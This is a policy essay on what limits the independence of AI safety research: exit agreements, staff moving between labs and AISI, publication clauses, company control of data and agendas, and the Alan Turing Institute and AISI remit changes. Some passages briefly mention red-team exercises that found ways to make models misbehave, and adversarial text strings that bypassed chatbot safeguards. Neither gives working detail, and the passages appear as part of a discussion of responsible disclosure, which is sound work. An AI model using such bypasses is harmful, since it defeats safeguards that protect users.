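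Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his shares to be free to speak, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI released current and former employees from those promises in May 2024, a spokesperson said in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

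### People who move between companies and the state

Safety researchers change employers often, partly because of pay. Korbak worked at Anthropic and then at AISI before he joined OpenAI. Balesni came from Apollo Research. Greenblatt has moved from Redwood to METR. All three have worked with or for organisations that test the companies or investigate their accidents.

Researchers who move from AI companies to public bodies bring knowledge that those bodies could hardly get in any other way. Somebody who has trained a frontier model knows which records exist, which tests are easy to pass and which answers from a company do not make sense. Similarly, a former AISI tester who joins a developer can explain what the government worries about and build the company's own tests accordingly.

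Researchers may stay loyal to a former employer or hope to please their next one. An AISI scientist who wants a job at a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it, even though the developer has no power over the scientist's current job. There is no good data on this in AI safety, but economists have studied it in other fields.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners approved significantly more patents for firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. Ed deHaan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2015 from the careers of 336 lawyers who brought accounting cases for the US financial regulator. The results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers pursue cases aggressively to show future employers their skill.

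Part of the difference may be how visible good work is. Lawyers win or lose cases in public, but few people notice when an examiner grants one doubtful patent among thousands. By that reasoning, AISI's staff have most to gain from rigour when other experts can see who found a fault and how. If only the developer reads a test report, no other potential employer knows how hard the tester looked.

Secondments make the problem worse, because the researcher already knows which employer they will return to. An engineer on loan to AISI from a developer should not test that developer's models or those of its rivals, but could safely help to build general testing software. The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, remain employees of their own organisations, so the company cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, though it can decline to invite them again.

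The British government can ask officials who leave to wait before taking a related job, and can bar them from lobbying it for up to two years. Long waits would protect AISI's independence but make recruitment harder, since many candidates take a large pay cut on the understanding that they can go back to industry. Keeping staff away from tests of a recent employer's models is easier, but even that would be difficult if the rule covered everyone who had ever worked for a developer, because it would exclude many of the people who know most about the models.

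Shares need a stricter rule than past employment. A tester who still owns £500,000 of shares in a developer loses money if the tests delay an important product, however fair-minded the tester is. Shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell, so AISI may have to either turn down such a candidate or bar them from working on that company's models.

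## Who decides what is published

A researcher with a secure job may still need a sponsor's permission to publish. Research contracts usually cover this in a few short clauses, whose wording determines whether the sponsor can only remove trade secrets or can block the whole paper.

| Clause | What the sponsor can do | Why an honest sponsor might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | Read the paper before it appears | To correct mistakes and look for secrets |
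| Deletion of confidential matter | Have information taken out | To protect trade secrets and customers' data |
| Patent delay | Hold the paper back while somebody applies for a patent | In Europe, publishing first normally destroys the right to a patent |
| Veto | Stop the paper altogether | To keep a dangerous finding from spreading |
| Ownership of data and code | Decide who can check the results or build on them | To use what it paid for |

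How much a sponsor can remove from a paper under a deletion clause depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers only information the sponsor supplied, the researchers can still publish everything they discovered. If it also covers their results, the sponsor can stop them from publishing those results.

Delays can also add up. Suppose a sponsor has 60 days to read each draft and can then ask for six months to file a patent. A paper that needs one revision could wait ten months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model it describes.

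Britain's Lambert agreements, a set of model contracts for universities and companies, limit these powers. The university tells the sponsor what it plans to publish, and the sponsor has a set number of days to object. The sponsor can ask the university to delay publication to allow time for a patent application, or to leave out the sponsor's confidential information. If the sponsor misses the deadline, the university may publish. The two sides negotiate the number of days, so a sponsor with more bargaining power can still get a long delay.

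### What AISI's grant terms allow

The DSIT agreement for the Alignment Project gives the government no review period, patent delay or veto. Its written terms are more generous than those of most agreements with companies.

The definition of confidential information is less reassuring, because it includes "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Researchers need written consent to disclose confidential information that belongs to the department. Their own results, which they own, should be exempt. But AISI's experts hold regular calls with the researchers they fund, and it may be unclear who owns an idea that came up in one.

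Researchers must also notify the department immediately of any event that could damage its reputation. A cautious university lawyer might read this as a duty to warn AISI before publishing a paper that criticises it. The department could then invoke the disrepute clause and stop paying. The agreement's dispute procedure does not cover the department's right to withhold money or end the grant.

The department's licence allows it to reproduce and publish the researchers' reports, data and code in support of other projects, so a recipient would find it hard to suppress a result that the department wanted known. The department may also publicise details from applications and progress reports, which could reveal an idea before the researchers have published it.

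These terms apply only to grants from the department. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and who funded it. Projects with venture capital might face further limits on commercial or sensitive information. Applicants therefore could not tell from the standard agreement what a private funder would ask for.

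AISI's earlier *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, run with UKRI in 2024, required recipients to make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence. UKRI could agree to exceptions in writing. The Alignment Project's agreement allows researchers to publish but does not require them to. Applicants had to describe how their work would have an impact, but under UK AISI's criteria that impact could come from sharing findings with selected organisations or putting them into practice.

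A duty to publish matters most when the recipient has a reason not to publish. A start-up that discovers a better way to monitor AI agents might prefer to sell it. The 2024 wording would have required the start-up to share the method unless UKRI agreed otherwise. A written exception leaves a record that somebody can later question.

### What US research centres let companies do

No survey covers publication clauses in AI safety research, so the best evidence is older and concerns university research in other fields. *For Knowledge and Profit* (Cohen, Florida and Randazzese, 1996) analyses a survey of American research centres that Cohen, Florida and Richard Goe first reported in 1994. They asked 437 universities to identify centres that took money from industry, and 92% replied. They found 1,056 centres with at least $100,000 a year in outside funding, some of it from companies, and 511 of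 these centres completed a detailed questionnaire.

Most of these centres (86%) also received government money, so they are a good historical comparison for mixed provision. More than three quarters reported that the main push to set them up came from university academics or administrators rather than from companies.

Companies could delay publication at 52.5% of the centres, have information deleted from papers at more than a third, and do both at 31.1%. Half of the centres that got most of their money from industry allowed deletion, compared with 30% of the others.

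Some restrictions also applied to conversation. At 21.3% of the centres, researchers sometimes could not share information about a project with colleagues elsewhere in their university, and at 13.4% they sometimes could not share it with others in the same centre. Cohen and colleagues point out that even laboratories doing secret military research tended to let their staff talk freely to each other.

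The survey measured what companies were allowed to do, not how often they did it. A company might have the right to delete information but never exercise it, or exercise it only to remove a customer's name. The questionnaire did not distinguish trade secrets from scientific findings. But even if a company never exercises the right, researchers may leave out a passage they expect it to object to.

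Surveys suggest that companies do use their power to delay publication. In a 1994 survey of life-science companies by David Blumenthal and colleagues, 58% of those that funded academic research typically required researchers to keep results confidential for more than six months to allow time to file a patent. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health allowed 30 to 60 days.

### What German researchers experienced

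*Delay and secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015) used a 2008 online survey that asked academics at German universities and public research institutes whether outside funding had delayed publication of their research or led to a partial or complete ban on publishing it. The study's 2011 working paper has usable answers from 1,060 people, of whom 856 had outside funding.

| | Some industry funding (341 people) | Other outside funding only (515 people) |
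|---|---|---|
| No delay or ban | 50% | 85% |
| Delay only | 9% | 7% |
| Partial or complete ban | 41% | 7% |

Based on the working paper's averages, about 60% of the engineers with industry funding had experienced a partial or complete publication ban, compared with about 20% of the life scientists. AI research is probably closer to engineering. About 30% of engineers with outside funding but no industry money also reported a ban. That is only 16 people, but it shows that companies are not the only sponsors that restrict publication. Czarnitzki and colleagues mention that military agencies also have reasons for secrecy.

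After allowing for differences such as field, publication record and size of budget, they estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of outside funding that came from industry increased an average researcher's probability of a delay or ban from 25.3% to 29.7%.

### Does company money cause the secrecy?

Neither survey can show whether company funding causes secrecy, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. An engineer who works on engine parts may attract more company money and also have more trade secrets to protect. If so, secrecy and company funding would go together even if the funding had no effect on secrecy.

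The American survey is also limited because every centre in it took some industry money, so there is no comparison group without any. It can show that centres with more company money gave companies more power over papers, but not that the money was the cause, because some of those centres may have chosen commercial work first and looked for sponsors afterwards.

The German study has a comparison group and addresses some of the other problems. Czarnitzki and colleagues corrected for the fact that researchers who win outside funding differ from those who don't. This reduced their estimate by 18% but left it clearly above zero. The correction does not account for why some funded researchers took company money and others did not.

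To address that, they looked for factors that might push researchers towards company funding without otherwise affecting secrecy, and chose gender and researchers' opinions of how transparently the European Union had judged their grant proposals. Somebody who distrusted the EU's referees might turn to industry instead. Company funding was still linked to secrecy, but these factors predicted company funding only weakly, and the new estimate was very imprecise. Opinions of referees may also reflect how commercial a person's research is. The paper acknowledges that the link may not be causal.

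Survey respondents were asked whether funding had *led* to a restriction, so their answers are about cause and not just correlation. But they were not asked which sponsor had imposed the restriction. Many researchers had several sponsors, and among those with any company funding, industry supplied on average only 28% of their outside money.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, comes closer to a causal test because individual researchers did not choose the funding cuts it examines. It follows researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. Afterwards they published less and patented more, and the lost papers tended to be of higher quality. An earlier version, *The Color of Money*, found that private money made up for the lower federal share. Publications could still have fallen partly because researchers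 had less money or faced more disruption, and the study does not measure bans or deletions. Still, it suggests that replacing public money with company money changes what researchers release.

If company money does cause some of the secrecy, it probably does so through clauses in the contract. A pooled fund that takes the same money without those clauses should avoid much of the problem, though neither survey tested that.

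### Meta and the 2020 US election

A fair publication clause does little if the sponsor controls the earlier stages of the research, as in Meta's joint study with outside academics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and recruited its 15 other members. Meta paid for the data collection but did not pay the academics.

The partners published their first four papers in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, they replaced some users' normal algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, the change had made no detectable difference to users' political polarisation.

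| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Questions | Academics and Meta's researchers together, with Meta's approval needed for each experiment |
| Raw data | Meta's staff handled it, partly to protect users' privacy |
| Analysis | The partners registered their plans before they saw the results |
| Final text | The lead academics had the last word, and Meta could not block a paper because of its findings |

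Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission". He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but argued in *Science* that the project should not be a model because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked, so they could not ask for records they did not know existed.

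The academics argue that they settled the most important protections before anybody knew the results. Registering their analyses in advance made it hard for either side to drop an unwelcome outcome unnoticed. Approved researchers can also reanalyse data from the project through an archive at the University of Michigan. No outsider could have changed the feeds of thousands of people without Meta's help. Without the collaboration, there would probably have been no experiment in 2020, or one that Meta ran alone and might not have published.

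This is a good defence of the papers but a weaker one of the arrangement, because readers could be misled even though Meta censored nothing. During the election, Meta altered its algorithm as part of temporary measures against harmful content. The experiment still compared two randomly chosen groups fairly, but it compared the chronological feed with the altered algorithm. Readers who wanted to know about the normal algorithm could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

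An AI developer could do something similar by changing a model's safeguards during an outside test. Researchers would need the right to see a record of every change to the system, as well as the right to publish. AI safety researchers could easily adopt the practice of registering the analysis in advance, at least for tests with a clear question. It would suit exploratory work less well, since researchers often discover strange behaviour they did not know to look for.

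### Delays at Google DeepMind

A company can stop its own employees from publishing a paper without a special clause. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made publication harder. The company delayed papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

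One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and another on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

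DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. The vetting rules are internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the six-month delay still applies or how many papers it has affected. Counting published papers would not help either, because a company could release hundreds and still hold back the most important ones.

Competition explains some of this. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, and rivals built products on it. A company that pays for its own research has no general duty to share its discoveries. The case for secrecy is much weaker if a paper shows that a product millions of people use is less safe than they think.

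### An American government study

Governments also hold back research. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, helped organise a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Teams of researchers attacked several AI systems, including a version of Meta's Llama model, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by spreading misinformation or leaking personal data. The teams also found some risk categories in NIST's own guidance too vague to be useful.

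*WIRED* revealed the study in August 2025 and reported that NIST had still not published it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that it was one of several AI documents the agency had held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. A former staff member said that publishing had become very difficult even under President Biden. NIST did not comment, so its own explanation is not public.

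The article made some of the results public, but other testers would need the report to copy the methods. If NIST still holds the report, anyone can request it under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agency could refuse on the grounds that the report is a draft or contains internal advice, and the applicant could then go to court.

The public had also paid for NIST's part in the study, so the agency had a stronger duty than a company to explain the delay. But researchers who sign a grant agreement with a veto at least know that they may lose control of a paper, while the teams in Virginia seem to have had no warning that a change of president could affect publication. Public funding without a company partner therefore does not guarantee publication.

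### Findings that could help attackers

The strongest reason to withhold a safety paper is that it might help somebody do harm. Publication cannot be undone, but a developer or government that withholds a paper can still release it later.

Delaying publication of a flaw helps more when someone can fix it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once, so a delay of a few weeks may prevent most of the harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a delay only gives others time to prepare, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

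Secrecy also causes harm. Businesses may keep using a faulty model because nobody has warned them, other developers may repeat the mistake, and safety researchers cannot develop defences against attacks they don't know about.

Computer security researchers have long followed a compromise in which they tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. AI researchers have done much the same. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues discovered strings of text that bypassed the safeguards of several leading chatbots, and they told the developers before publishing the method.

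A harder case comes from biology, where two teams in 2011 altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared within three months. The board's members disagreed about the danger, but neither the laboratories nor their rivals decided alone.

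### A rule for separating danger from embarrassment

A contract could allow a sponsor to withhold details that would help somebody harm other people, but not findings that would merely embarrass the sponsor or cost it sales. It might work like this:

1. The sponsor has 30 days to read the paper. If it does not object, the researchers may publish.
2. To object, it must mark the exact passage and explain in writing how somebody could use it to cause harm.
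3. The researchers may still publish the fact that they found a fault, how serious it is and which model has it.
4. They may publish the marked passage after 90 days, or sooner if the developer fixes the fault, unless an independent reviewer extends the delay.
5. The reviewer settles disputes and publishes the number of objections from each sponsor and how many succeeded.

A separate clause could protect trade secrets that the sponsor gave the researchers, as the Lambert agreements do. It should not cover what the researchers discovered themselves.

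Under this rule, DeepMind could not have blocked publication of a comparison showing that Gemini was less safe than its rivals, because publishing it would not have revealed how to attack Gemini. OpenAI might have had up to 90 days to repair ChatGPT's weaknesses before a paper on them was published. NIST could have withheld the prompts its teams used, but would have had to publish the number of successful attacks and the criticism of its own guidance.

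Some findings would still be hard to judge. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, for example, may be both dangerous to publish and commercially valuable. In its written explanation, a company would at least have to justify a deletion by the danger alone, and the reviewer could reject any deletion that made sense only as a way to protect the business. The reviewer would need technical knowledge and access to secrets, and few people have both without close ties to a developer or a government.

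Even a short description of a fault can help an attacker who did not know such a fault was possible. The reviewer would need the power to delay publication of the description too in extreme cases, such as when a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon. The government should still see the full paper immediately.

A government could put the rule into its grant agreements immediately, but developers could still refuse access on these terms. A fund could reduce that risk by agreeing the same terms with several developers before choosing projects, so that no company would be the only one to accept them.

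## Who decides what is studied

Permission to publish is of little use to researchers who cannot get the money or data to study a question. A funder can steer research by choosing the topics in a call for proposals, selecting among applicants, or controlling which data and AI models researchers may use.

| Way of steering | What it affects | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of a call | Which proposals people bother to write | The call, but not the ideas that researchers dropped because of it |
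| Choice of applicants | Who can hire staff and publish more | The winners, but rarely the rejected proposals |
| Data and models | Which questions anyone can answer | Sometimes the terms of access, but not the records the owner keeps back |

These choices come before the one in Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model, which begins once a scientist has an idea.

Industrial selection, which spread convenient methods in heart medicine, can also change which topics a field studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 researchers study alignment and 40 study bias in AI, and that each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of the alignment researchers, who hire assistants and publish three papers each. Bias research falls from 40% of the field's papers to 29%, although none of the researchers has changed topic. The company has only selected people whose work it already liked. If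 ten of the bias researchers had switched to alignment to get the money, the company would also have influenced what they studied.

A public funder can offset selection by paying for research on the neglected topic. Influence is harder to undo, because the people who knew that topic best may have left it for other work.

### What companies study themselves

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the publications of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research and sorted them into eight categories. They split credit for joint papers, so if half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company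 got credit for half a paper.

On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are shares of each group's papers on generative AI.

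| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. Commercial incentives would produce this pattern, because customers notice a model's errors, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. But the two groups wrote equally little about effects on behaviour, so company control cannot fully explain which topics are studied.

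The counts are small, and a search for particular words misses papers that use different ones. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers it found were safety or reliability research. The study also leaves out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, although these often cover risks such as persuasion.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from commercial incentives and from a school of thought about existential risk that spread through the companies and later some universities. Their data cannot separate the two causes. A company worried about its sales has little reason to publish papers on how its product might end humanity, so the interest in catastrophe probably comes more from the researchers' beliefs. A count of papers also cannot show that a subject is neglected. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely could conclude from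 the same figures that researchers spend too much time on finance.

### When only the company has the data

Companies can see how millions of people use their models, while outsiders mostly depend on press reports of incidents and a few collections of old conversations. Strauss and colleagues point out that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people using the company's own app but not business customers who build products on its models. Without usage records, an academic cannot find out how often a fault occurs in ordinary use, even if a funder wants to know.

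They propose treating these records rather like data on financial trades. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The law would protect companies from some of the liability that disclosure might create, since they have little reason to hand over evidence that could be used to sue them.

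However, missing data is a poor explanation for some of the gaps. Anyone can recruit volunteers to talk to a public chatbot and measure whether it changes their opinions, so the obstacle there is more likely to be cost or a lack of interest.

### Papers that companies pay for

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied sponsorship, whereas Strauss and colleagues mostly measured what companies told their own employees to study. It used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who had funded each one. The share funded by companies rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over the five years to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and other bodies, mainly public and charitable, funded about 51%. The rest named no funder.

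The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. But the type of funding is a poor guide to how often other researchers cite any one paper. The correlation is 0.133, which means that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. (The paper gives 13.3%, which treats the correlation itself as the share explained.)

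The differences in subject matter are small too. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their references to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. Papers in all three groups cited their own group more than expected, and company-funded papers did so the least. These figures do not show that company money greatly narrows what AI researchers read.

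The study may understate the companies' role. Employees who write a paper as part of their job may not acknowledge a sponsor, and the paper then counts as unfunded. Acknowledgements may also leave out free computing or access to models. The study covers AI research generally and stops in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so it provides little evidence about who pays for safety research today.

Neither study can show whether company money changed what researchers studied or went to researchers who already favoured those topics, because neither followed them before and after they took the money. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their topics diverged over the next few years. Companies and pooled funds have the records needed for this.

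### Evidence from medicine

Medical research offers more evidence of deliberate steering. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry sponsorship and research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and unsponsored research, and showed that companies favour research on products they can sell. These comparisons have the same weakness as the AI studies. The other 17 used companies' internal documents, which showed industries promoting topics that supported their legal and political positions. Such documents can reveal intent, but most come from lawsuits against companies already under suspicion.

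*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, found that when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular subjects, it took a large amount to move biomedical scientists even a short distance from their existing work. A modest grant is therefore more likely to attract people who already study the subject. AI safety researchers may switch more easily, since many of their methods work on several topics and few need a specialised laboratory.

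### What safety researchers say

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, to find out why so few safety studies use methods that involve human participants, such as experiments or interviews. Respondents in every discipline the researchers compared thought these methods should be used more than they used them themselves.

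Respondents rated obstacles from 0 to 4, giving lack of time an average of 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and harm to their careers only 0.9. One interviewee had dropped a $300,000 study after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, so the same money could have paid for at least 300 of them. A funder that judges success by the number of papers will therefore tend to favour computational work, even if it has no preference between methods.

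Some of the pressure came from supervisors, who discouraged several interviewees from doing research with people. One doctoral student planned to fit such research into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A manager at a nonprofit worried that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people believe these companies because they employ the best scientists.

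Bo and colleagues argue that funding calls framed in technical terms, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and AISI's Alignment Project, discourage people from writing other kinds of proposal. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing what people submit under different wordings, and the Alignment Project did fund a team of economists.

The sample is also skewed towards academia. About 71% of respondents worked there, and only one interviewee worked in industry. People who volunteered for an interview were probably keener than most on research with human participants, and all of the paper's authors do such research themselves.

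### Fairness research with Amazon's money

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon launched a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10m over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The first call for proposals, from NSF, had a budget of $7.6m and offered between $750,000 and $1.25m per project. Only universities and nonprofits could apply.

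Amazon had no part in choosing the winners. The 2019 call listed no restriction on Amazon's employees and consultants joining projects, but by 2021 NSF let them join only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that role. These rules are stricter than the Alignment Project's, which let funders score applications.

Amazon had more influence over the subject. The two partners presented the programme jointly, and its stated aim was AI that people would readily accept and deploy. Every lead researcher needed expertise in computer science, and every project had to show "computational innovation". In 2019 NSF returned proposals unreviewed if they lacked a section on embedding the work in real systems. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether employers should use software to reject job applicants at all would have struggled to meet these conditions.

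NSF had its own reasons for wanting practical research. It argued in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that questions based on real data and systems would let companies apply the results quickly. But Amazon's involvement did not confine the programme to questions that flattered companies. The call invited work on the limits of fairness, such as proofs that a system cannot satisfy two definitions of fairness at once. Such proofs could embarrass a company that advertises its products as fair. The 2021 version added sociology and economics to the list of relevant disciplines.

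AIwire (2019) reported that sceptics worried from the start that large companies were gaining too much influence over what counts as fair AI. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made the same objection in *Nature*. He calculated that the $7.6m was about 0.03% of Amazon's research spending in 2018, and argued that NSF was lending the company its legitimacy. Amazon's record on fairness was in question at the time. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that its face analysis software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 31% of the time, a finding Amazon disputed. Both criticisms of the programme came before its first awards, so they concern its design, not any suppression of results by Amazon.

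Matched funding can give a company influence over public money as well as its own. If NSF would have funded the same fairness projects anyway, Amazon just doubled the budget. But if NSF would otherwise have spent more on studying whether to use such systems at all, Amazon helped direct $20m while contributing $10m. The award budgets NSF lists leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave to each project.

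### The Alan Turing Institute

Governments can steer a joint institute even more firmly than companies can. The British government announced the Alan Turing Institute in 2014 and promised it £42m over five years. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder that is now part of UKRI. Each founding university put in £5m, and eight more universities joined in 2018. The institute has also taken money from companies, charities and the defence and security services. It is legally an independent charity.

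In 2024 a panel of outside experts reported to EPSRC on the Alan Turing Institute's first five years (EPSRC, 2024). The panel found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024). It also thought it important to sustain core funding at a level that would let the institute carry out its strategy, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. That strategy covered health and the environment as well as defence.

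UKRI agreed to give the Alan Turing Institute £100m over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. The government had announced the funding in the March 2024 budget, a month before the panel published its report, so ministers could not use the published criticisms to bargain for reform.

Many staff were already unhappy. In early 2024 more than 180 signed a letter about diversity after the institute appointed four men to senior posts. That December, 93 signed another letter, saying they had no confidence in its leaders. In 2025 the institute cut jobs and cancelled projects as it tried to concentrate on fewer subjects.

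### The minister's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's board proposing a shift to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. A fellow minister confirmed the proposal in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Kyle also suggested that the institute needed leaders with relevant experience, and warned that the government could review its long-term funding the following year.

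In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public money, presiding over a toxic culture and failing to fulfil the charity's mission. They also feared that the threat to its funding could cause the institute to collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September.

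*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that, at a staff meeting afterwards, managers said work on health and the environment might continue with other funders' money, but ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the magazine that he welcomed some defence work but that making it almost the institute's only subject perverted the original mission. He wanted the institute to advise the government on regulating AI. The science department replied that the institute was independent but relied heavily on public funding, so it was fair for the government to have some input.

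The change was less complete than critics feared. In October the institute announced a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks and another on environmental forecasting, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute Underperformance Review* reports that the Charity Commission closed its case in March 2026 after giving the trustees regulatory advice, and that the chair, Doug Gurr, resigned on 1 April. Regulatory advice tells trustees how to meet their duties and is milder than an official warning. It does not confirm everything the staff alleged or clear the institute.

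UKRI published its own review days later. It found excellent science but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists five recommendations: a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core; clearer priorities and governance; the return of external scientific advice; better relations with important partners, including seats on the board; and an agreed way of measuring value for money. UKRI wanted a plan by September and intended to have it independently assessed.

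By the autumn the institute had a new chief executive, George Williamson. According to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, his priority was national resilience, but he also wanted to work on weather forecasting, agriculture and disinformation, and regarded climate change as part of national security. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a further review had found "positive progress".

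### Accountability or lost freedom?

Much of this was accountability of the kind Bovens describes. The institute spent public money and had to explain itself to reviewers, who could question its leaders and publish a judgement. Staff took their complaints to a regulator with legal powers. The chief executive and the chair left, and the institute had to produce a plan. A frontier developer that spent £100m of its own money badly would not have faced a similar process.

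None of the faults found by the 2024 review required the institute to turn to defence. It could have repaired its governance and finances while continuing to study health. The reviewers had grounds for wanting fewer projects, but the institute could have concentrated on any of several subjects, and a minister chose defence. UKRI judged the institute's strategic alignment nine months after the minister had changed what it was supposed to align with, so that judgement does not show whether the change was right. Nor does the November finding, since an institute can make progress towards a badly chosen goal.

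Some researchers lost more freedom than others. A university professor with a part-time post at the institute could take a cancelled project back to the university and look for another funder, but an employee whose job depended on the project had no such protection. Ministers showed little interest in digital society and policy, the field most likely to produce criticism of how the government uses or regulates AI, though there is no sign that they asked for particular findings.

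The institute was therefore held to account but also lost freedom, and the accountability made that loss easier to bring about. Years of poor management had left it with few defenders, even among its own staff. A well-run institute with several large funders might have accepted some defence work and refused the rest. This institute's charitable status gave its trustees a legal right to refuse, but refusing would have risked most of its income.

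### A new name for AISI

The government could change AISI's remit without the agreement of any trustees. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

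Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That was largely true of its tests for dangerous abilities, but a year earlier AISI had published findings on racial bias in an image generator, a subject the new remit excluded. The exclusion alarmed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a charity that studies the social effects of AI.

The case for the change is that a small institute should do what nobody else can. Few universities could safely test whether a model helps with making a biological weapon, but they can study bias without secret knowledge. AISI did not abandon research on society. Bo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on people's emotional reliance on AI, which AISI's Chris Summerfield co-authored.

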